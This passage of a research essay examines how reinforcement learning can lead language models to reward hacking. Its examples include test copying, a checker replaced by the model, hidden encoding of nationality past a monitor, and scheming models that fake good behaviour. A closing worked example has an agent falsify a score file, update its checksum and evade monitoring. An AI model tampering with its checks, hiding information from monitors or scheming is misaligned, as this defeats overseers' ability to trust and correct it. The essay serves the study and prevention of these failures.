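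The experiment can't show how a model finds a new exploit, because the researchers put the wrong answers into the network's earlier training. The calculation also leaves out other effects of shared parameters that Li and colleagues found to be about as large. They suggest that the number of tasks on which an exploit works may explain why some studies find that models merely inherit exploits, while others, including Countdown-Code, find that they are amplified, but they have not tested this on the language models in those studies.

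The distinction between shared and separate wrong answers would matter for which flaws a developer fixes first. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted both kinds and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy after training, compared with 90.9% for removing the separate ones. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. The checker's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer could not have told from the training curve which repair was better.

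### Settling on the first behavior that pays

An exploit found early can keep a model from discovering a better strategy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) looks for this effect in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small navigation problems from 2017. The model sees a grid of characters and chooses its moves. Some of the problems have both a visible reward, used for training, and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

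The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, all four scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between the visible reward and the hidden score, so the training produced the gap.

In the Boat Race problem, the model is supposed to complete laps of a circuit and gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also collect this reward by stepping on and off one arrow tile indefinitely. The models learned to do this. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 in visible reward with a hidden score near zero, while complete laps would have given a hidden score of almost 50. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models found this exploit immediately and never sampled a lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

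The researchers' own results also raise the possibility that training would barely have favored laps even after the model sampled one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that they tested without further training, did complete laps, but its visible reward was only about 24. If the two tests are comparable, that is barely more than the loop earns. The researchers estimate that the highest possible visible reward is about 50, which would mean the looping model missed more reward, but no model in the study came close to that figure.

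A second problem, Absent Supervisor, has the same ambiguity. The model can take a shortcut across a certain tile. Crossing it loses the model points only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts it as a violation. The models learned to take the shortcut. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe route, so more exploration would not be enough to make the model behave safely.

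Island Navigation is better evidence that training can get stuck in a local optimum, because its visible reward matches the designers' goal. The model loses one point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or walks into the water. The smaller models settled into the local optimum of heading for the water, since drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering around. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. The 7-billion-parameter model failed in the same way, and only one run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal.

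Several standard remedies did not solve the problem. Giving credit for individual steps led to the same behavior in the two problems where the researchers tried it. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut but didn't prevent it, and showing the model ten past moves instead of two made no difference. A small entropy bonus had no effect, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent. The researchers suggest that varying individual tokens is a poor way to explore because a model has to stick with an alternative for many moves before being rewarded for it.

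The largest model's runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor were stopped before they converged because of cost, so longer training might have changed the outcome. Training worked well at every model size on another problem, where the layout changes between training and testing. The failures are therefore specific to problems where an easy behavior is rewarded first.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of a long series of rewarded strategies is older and involves no language model. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each moment, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no direct reward for doing so.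 The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

New strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| First games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
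| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Agents could ride a box because the simulation let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move both. The researchers hadn't planned for this and had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage.

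Agents that begin by moving almost at random would hardly ever ride a box to a shelter. By the time the seekers learned to do it, they could already use ramps, and the hiders' play had made finding another way in rewarding. The seekers reached this exploit through a series of rewarded strategies that no designer had planned.

The competition also meant that there was always more reward to gain, because any strategy that made the hiders win made the seekers lose and gave them an incentive to find a counter-strategy. A developer who fixes one exploit after another during training might have a similar effect, because each fix removes the reward for the model's current exploit, and a different exploit can then score above average.

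The last exploit still took about 270 million more games after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers had to bring a box to the ramp, climb onto the box and steer it to the shelter, and they earned nothing for the first steps unless the last one succeeded. With the default batch size, the agents learned to lock the ramps away after about 132 million games, but with a quarter of that size or less, training never converged. Fewer strategies appeared when the surroundings varied less from game to game. The main result comes from three runs, which is enough to show that such a series of strategies can occur, but not how often to expect one.

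### Behavior that training never scored

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether hacking on the arithmetic puzzle carries over to ordinary programming. They gave the trained models HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and showed them up to three tests for each. Another language model then judged which solutions that passed those tests were hacks. The figures below are shares of passing solutions.

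| Model | Before fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. On a harder set of programming problems, all three models ended between 10% and 14%. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of change.

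On the puzzles, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked by replacing the check. When the models hacked on HumanEval, they mostly copied the expected answers from the visible tests into the program. They couldn't have practiced this on the puzzles, so training had made them more likely to use an exploit it had never rewarded. The exploit was simple, though, and the models had already used it occasionally before training.

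*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same kind of carryover to more serious behavior. It trained models in a simple environment built to encourage reward hacking, then tested them on separate evaluations of misaligned behavior, including one that measures whether a model disrupts a system monitoring it. Learning to hack made the models score worse on these evaluations, while training in an environment without the loophole reduced misaligned behavior. These results are averages over four or five training runs per setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a possible case outside the laboratory. A training run increasingly reinforced cheating, which may have contributed to OpenAI's models breaking into another company's systems during a later evaluation.

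How much carries over depends on the instructions given during training as well as the behavior rewarded. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that it may use the loophole, then removes the instruction afterward. Khalifa and colleagues found that two models hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the same method reduced the spread of misaligned behavior. One explanation is that the updates mostly strengthen hacking in response to the instruction, so they have less effect when it is absent.

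*Shallow Beliefs* also tried a version of the method that fine-tunes a model on artificial documents, to give it a belief that would prevent hacking from spreading to other behavior. In tests, the model seemed to have adopted the belief, but learning to hack still made it more misaligned. The documents had also made it more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, mainly in the test involving the monitor.

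### Taking away the payoff

A developer who can detect an exploit can reduce its reward. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving hacks a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. All three penalties eventually kept hacking below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. Larger penalties, which make a hack's reward fall below the average sooner, worked better. The largest also reduced hacking on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to change the check reduced hacking faster but badly damaged honest performance, which fell to zero under the stricter of two such instructions.

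Penalties require the developer to recognize the exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), to prevent multi-step exploits that the developer can't recognize.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes a program to pass them. Easy tests and thorough tests are both valid, and each earns 0.9. The program then earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.5 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, which total 1.9 for easy tests and 1.4 for thorough ones. It therefore teaches the model to write easy tests because of the reward that comes later, even though writing them earns no more than writing thorough ones.

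MONA updates each step using only the reward for that step. Both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training has no reason to favor the easy ones. To let the model plan ahead anyway, an overseer can add a second reward for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The model then chooses an action a in state s to maximize

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards from all later steps. The overseer must judge the step without using its actual outcome. The approval is a form of shaping, but it follows the overseer's idea of what leads to success instead of what turned out to pay.

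Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests and then a program, as in the example. They told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it received less reward in training but wrote better programs. Both versions found and tried the exploit during training, but MONA kept the later reward from making the first step more common.

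In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the text, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor didn't detect this, and the decisions scored higher than they could have without nationality. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap didn't affect its score.

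The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earns a reward for each block it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can push in two. An agent that planned only one step ahead, guided by the overseer's approval, pushed in one block as intended. Agents that planned over longer stretches learned to obstruct the camera. When the approval was less accurate, an agent had to plan further ahead to succeed, but the researchers could still choose a planning distance that avoided the exploit.

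The benefit disappears if the approval depends on what happens later. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used its result as the approval. The model being trained learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the copy responded to the tone and the setup step was therefore rewarded.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, they don't recommend the method for current systems and suggest better monitoring instead.

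MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the second half of the programming task, a model can still copy the expected outputs into its program. MONA would not prevent the Countdown-Code hacks either, since the model changes the check and receives the reward in a single response. A developer could divide long responses into smaller steps, but each step would then need its own evaluation. Training with MONA could also still reinforce a habit such as reading test files if the overseer approved of it because it helps with honest work.

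## Does the lack of rewarded steps keep extreme strategies out of reach?

Most of the exploits in those experiments were close to what the models already did. The more worrying possibilities are further away, such as an agent that falsifies the records of its own performance, or a model that behaves well in training only because it wants to gain power later. There is a natural argument that reinforcement learning won't reach strategies like these:

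1. Updates strengthen only behavior that the model samples.
2. Extreme strategies are too unlikely for a run to sample.
3. A run can therefore reach them only through a chain of intermediate behaviors.
4. Each behavior in the chain has to earn more than the policy's current average.
5. For extreme strategies, there is usually no such chain.

People rarely state this argument in full, but part of it resembles the 2022 claim by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, that reward is not the optimization target. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, rather than giving the agent a goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for throwing away trash. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of finding and lifting trash. The robot may later work out that the button triggers these changes, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because no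 earlier reward strengthened thoughts about doing so. Some proofs that a learner eventually learns the highest-reward policy assume that it tries every action again and again, which no real system does.

Turner was arguing about what agents come to want, and did not claim that extreme strategies are unreachable. The thesis also has a limited scope. In the LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd quotes Turner as saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the world.

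The most direct objection to Turner's thesis is that doing the task well and getting the most reward constantly differ in small ways. A model trained on human ratings can nearly always score a little higher by thinking about what the rater will like. Attention to reward therefore earns slightly more reward from the start, and the model doesn't have to discover a distant strategy first. Defenders of the thesis can answer that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it, including a plain interest in the task. That answer is weaker the more often doing the task well fails to earn the most reward.

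### Do updates strengthen only what the model samples?

A network with shared parameters can reach extreme strategies even without rewarded steps leading to them. For example, models that had learned to cheat at Countdown-Code's puzzles also copied expected answers more often on ordinary programming problems.

Small changes of this kind can multiply when a strategy needs several unlikely choices. Suppose it needs three, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the model carries it out once in a billion rollouts. A run of 5.3 million rollouts, like R1-Zero's, would have about a 0.5% chance of containing it. If training on other tasks makes each choice 20 times as likely, the strategy becomes 8,000 times as likely, and a run of the same size would contain it about 42 times.

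A model may carry over a way of choosing actions from earlier tasks, rather than a particular action. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model's behavior in terms of motivations, each of which favors actions expected to lead to some result. It uses the term broadly enough to include a tendency to close brackets after opening them. A reward-seeking motivation favors whatever the model expects to earn reward. A model that has learned on thousands of honest tasks to choose actions based on what the grader checks will probably do the same on a task where the grader is easy to fool.

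A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reward-seeking emerges, points out that varied training should favor such general patterns, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to others. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task. A trick with an advantage of 0.5 on one kind and no effect on the others has an average advantage of 0.0005 across all tasks. A habit of thinking about the grader, with an advantage of only 0.01 on every task, averages 0.01. If the two start out equally common, the general habit gets 20 times as much reinforcement.

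A defender of the reassuring argument can reply that carryover is haphazard. It suppressed some exploits and amplified others in Li and colleagues' experiments, and the cheating that spread to ordinary programming was something the models already did occasionally. This reply is fair, but it replaces the claim that unsampled behavior stays as rare as it was with the weaker claim that it doesn't become common enough to matter. Researchers would have to measure whether that holds for each kind of training.

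### Searching inside a single rollout

Guessing a six-digit code takes a million attempts on average, but a model that finds the code in a manual needs only one. Reasoning can shorten a search in the same way. A model that writes out its thoughts before acting can consider a plan, see why it would fail and consider another within one rollout. The trainer doesn't have to reward the intermediate steps, because the model takes them to get the result it expects.

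Planning can make a complicated strategy much less distant. Suppose a strategy takes 30 actions, and a model without a plan has a 1 in 10 chance of taking each one. It would complete the strategy once in 10³⁰ rollouts, a distance of 30. A model that has adopted the plan might have a 98% chance of taking each action, and would then complete the strategy 55% of the time. If the model adopts the plan once in 10,000 rollouts, the strategy is at a distance of about 4, almost all of which comes from how rarely the model adopts the plan.

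Herd therefore thinks Turner's thesis leaves out the systems that matter most. People plan with a model of the world, at least for important decisions, and Herd expects advanced AI systems to do the same and to maximize reward unless developers build them very carefully. Language models are harder to classify, because the usual updates are model-free but the resulting network can plan. Another comment in *When is reward ever the optimization target* contains a related objection, that the thesis fails even for model-free training because of meta-learning, in which a trained network comes to run its own learning algorithm.

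A language model may not need to invent the plan either, because its training text can include accounts of reward hacking, security flaws and fictional computers that deceive their makers. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original thesis did not account for this. A model can think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts.

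Anthropic's *Persona selection model* explains an assistant's behavior as that of a character learned in pretraining (the initial training on text) and refined afterward. On this view, a strategy is close to the starting behavior if it suits the character. That could be reassuring, since an honest and helpful character wouldn't falsify records. But Anthropic is less confident that the explanation will continue to hold, because longer and more intensive training after pretraining may make models less like characters. This later training already grew substantially in scale during 2025.

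The defender has two good replies about planning. First, being able to describe a strategy doesn't make a model likely to carry it out. A model can explain how burglars open locks and still be very unlikely to try it during a coding task. Second, a plan that the model has never practiced has to work without feedback from earlier attempts. If the plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 12% of the time.

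The other reply is that Turner's original point still applies to a model that can plan. Working out how to get a high score only matters to a model that cares about the score or something the score would bring. Some defenders add that an agent with foresight might deliberately avoid a large reward because the update would change what it wants, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Critics answer that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and that a planner trained to predict reward would normally pursue it. Planning makes extreme strategies easier to find, but whether the model chooses them presumably depends on what earlier training has made it care about.

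### Honest skills as stepping stones

Even if a model needs a chain of rewarded steps, training on honest work may reward most of them. To falsify a record, an agent has to find the right file, understand who may change it, get around errors and write a script that works. Ordinary programming requires the same skills, and developers reward them on purpose. By the end of training, a strategy that once needed several unlikely steps may differ from normal work by only one unusual decision.

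Not every step has to earn more than average. A search can get past the steps that don't through chance, rewards for related behavior, or an occasional setback that turns out to be useful. These routes are slow or unreliable, so they weaken the requirement for rewarded steps but don't remove it.

The defender's best reply here is the reward ceiling, which means that tampering earns no extra reward if honest work already passes every test. This is strong protection on tasks the model has mastered, but filters like NVIDIA's remove those tasks from training, so a larger share of the remaining prompts are ones on which the model often fails. A perfect exploit has an advantage of only 0.05 on a task the model passes 95% of the time, compared with 0.95 on a task it passes 5% of the time. Choosing tasks that are useful for learning therefore also tends to select tasks on which cheating can add more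 reward.

Developers can also penalize intermediate steps that look like misconduct, such as changing the permissions on a grader's files. Training would then have to pass through lower-reward behavior to get from honest work to the exploit. But the penalty applies only to steps that someone notices, and it can make hidden versions of them relatively more rewarding, as in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment. Developers can hardly penalize reading files or writing scripts, since honest work depends on them.

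As long as honest solutions are much more common than cheating, the rich-get-richer effect also increases their lead. This should protect quite well against cheating on many ordinary tasks. It gives no protection when a task is impossible or far too hard, because there are no honest successes to reinforce.

### Nobody has listed the paths

The claim that no chain of rewarded steps leads to an extreme strategy is hard to check. A developer can show that one suspected path doesn't lead there, but there may be many others, as there were for Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms.

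Joe Carlsmith gives a similar warning in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behavior in training. People have found it obvious that an eye could not evolve through small useful changes, and they were wrong. Intuitions about where small changes can lead may be even less reliable for a large neural network, because it has so many parameters.

More varied training also creates more paths to extreme strategies. As an invented example, suppose that a strategy lacks one rewarded step, and that each of 1,000 kinds of task has a 0.1% chance of supplying it. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one kind of task supplies the step. A step that any one kind of task is unlikely to supply may therefore still be present somewhere in a large training mixture.

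The same numbers can also support the claim that a lack of rewarded steps keeps extreme strategies out of reach. If the strategy lacks five steps and each independently has a 63% chance of turning up, all five turn up only about 10% of the time. The theory of gaps also shows that a missing step can be a serious barrier. Variety in the tasks removes some paths too, because exploits that work on only a few tasks earn less reward overall.

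When we know of no path of rewarded steps to a strategy named in advance, we have a decent reason to doubt that a run will reach it, but a much weaker reason to think the run will reach no extreme strategy at all. If a run had an independent 10% chance of reaching each of ten extreme strategies, it would reach at least one about 65% of the time.

### Carlsmith on scheming

In Carlsmith's sense, a scheming model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or for other AIs. Unlike a model that falsifies a record, it doesn't have to do anything extreme during training. It can earn its reward through good performance and wait until later to seize power. Training only has to produce the motive, so it is little reassurance that a rollout in which the model seizes power is very unlikely.

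Carlsmith describes two main ways this could happen. In the first, the model picks up a long-term goal for unrelated reasons. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might come to want as many gold coins as possible over all time. If it later understands that it is in training, it may realize that performing well protects this goal from being changed. In the second, training turns a short-term goal into a long-term one because a scheming model would earn more reward.

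The lack of rewarded steps is mainly an objection to this second route. Gradient descent makes tiny changes to a model's parameters that raise reward immediately, so it would reach scheming only if each tiny change along the way raised reward. Suppose a model is curious, but only within the current task, and an update makes it care about a slightly longer period. If it still couldn't escape retraining in that time, it would have no new reason to scheme, and its reward wouldn't rise. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family soon. No tiny change to the connections in his brain seems likely to make him devote himself to the distant future.

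These steps are between parameter settings, while most of the steps discussed so far were between sampled behaviors, but the objection has the same form. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith calls the objection relatively strong but doesn't think anyone should rely on it. *Scheming AIs* also describes a mixed case that largely avoids the objection. A long-term drive might arise among many others and cause a little scheming. Once the reasoning behind the scheming works, each small increase in the drive's influence could raise reward. A partly scheming model would then be a rewarded stepping stone to a fully scheming one.

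It is less clear how such a drive would first gain influence. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks how a schemer with good goals would do so, and suggests that it would probably have to reward-hack. If other schemers would have to do the same, developers might see ordinary exploits first.

Even if small changes toward scheming are rewarded, training might still produce a model that doesn't scheme, because other goals would get just as much reward. Carlsmith asks which of these equally rewarded goals is closest to the model's current goals. A great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them may be close by. Similarly, if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of a house, the nearest is probably Chinese.

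But training has rewarded the intended goals all along, so they may be even nearer. A model that has learned to collect round gold objects needs only a slight correction to collect gold coins, and correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty seems an easier change than acquiring a plan to escape. The difference is greater if a model's goals are bound up with its skills in a tangle of habits aimed at the current task. Another comment on the same Redwood post objects that counting possible goals proves nothing without explaining which ones neural networks tend to learn.

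The lack of rewarded steps is a weaker objection to the accidental route, where the long-term goal doesn't arise from its usefulness for scheming. The developer can instead try to train away long-term goals before the model understands that it is in training, by offering it fewer coins now in exchange for more later and penalizing it for accepting. Carlsmith notes that these tests may not cover all the goals the model could have picked up, that pretraining may already have taught it most of what it needs to understand its situation, and that it might acquire a long-term goal after it understands. Carlsmith finds the two routes together fairly worrying but doesn't claim that either is likely to succeed.

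Redwood Research's later posts focus more on which motivations training would keep than on how they first arise. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* focuses on the patterns of thought that act in ways that best ensure their own selection. *Fitness-Seekers* names three families of motivations that would do this as well as possible. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it such as influence after training. Schemers want something that this influence would let them achieve. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce the best-rewarded behavior. If all three earn the same reward, which one training produces may depend heavily on how easily it can reach each one. That seems to favor kludges, because training can build one from parts that each earn reward separately.

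### An agent that can edit its score

Suppose an agent does programming tasks on a computer where a file lists ten checks of its work. The training program reads the file and gives a reward equal to the fraction of checks marked as passed. Honest work passes four checks, so the average reward is 0.4. An agent that marked all ten as passed would earn 1.

In the simplest version, each line of the file counts separately, so changing one failed check to a pass raises the reward by 0.1. The agent might begin with something almost defensible, such as marking a check as passed because it failed only when the computer was slow. If it does this in one rollout in 1,000, the two-action formula predicts that the habit becomes dominant after about 5,000 units of time. If an agent with this habit changes a second line in one rollout in ten, that change becomes dominant after only about 70 more units. If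 the remaining changes are equally easy, the agent marks all ten checks as passed after about 5,400 units in total.

This version is also easy to defend. Suppose a monitor catches a fraction c of the edits and sets their reward to zero. A single edit then earns 0.5 × (1 − c) on average, which is less than honest work earns when c is above 20%.

Now suppose the file ends with a checksum, a number calculated from everything else in the file. If the agent changes a line without updating the checksum, the training program rejects the file and gives no reward. Partial edits now reduce the agent's reward by 0.4, so training makes them rarer. A complete edit still earns 1, but the agent has to find the file, decide to falsify it and calculate the new checksum. If the probabilities of these steps are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, the agent does all three on average once in 100 million rollouts.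 A run of 5.3 million rollouts has about a 5% chance of containing such an edit, so the reassuring argument works well here.

The lack of rewarded steps is a weaker barrier if the same run teaches the agent to search file systems and repair damaged files as part of honest work. If the agent can then do each of those parts half the time, it makes a complete edit once in 4,000 rollouts, or about 1,300 times in a run of that size. The decision to falsify the file is as rare as before, but it is now the only rare part. Stopping these edits through monitoring also becomes harder, because a complete edit earns more on average than honest work unless the monitor catches over 60% of them.

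Finally, suppose the agent can work out the complete edit on its own. While investigating why its work failed, it reads the file, realizes that the training program relies on it, and sees that changing a line would require a new checksum. It then writes one script that changes both the line and the checksum. The checksum no longer prevents the edit, and the agent doesn't need rewarded steps toward it, because it predicts that partial edits would fail and makes the complete one instead.

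If the agent understands all this in one rollout in ten and its script works 80% of the time, how often the edit appears depends on how willing the agent is to cheat. If that willingness is 1 in 1,000, the edit appears about 400 times in the run, more than enough for training to start strengthening it. At 1 in 100 million, the edit has about a 0.4% chance of appearing at all.

Earlier rewards can change this willingness even if nobody intends them to. An agent that has learned on other tasks to excuse failed checks may be much more willing to cheat by the time it understands the checksum. It doesn't have to value reward for its own sake. An agent that just wants its checks to pass may see the file as one more thing to fix. The developer can probably best prevent this early, while the agent can manage only small edits and catching one in five is enough to make them lose reward on average.
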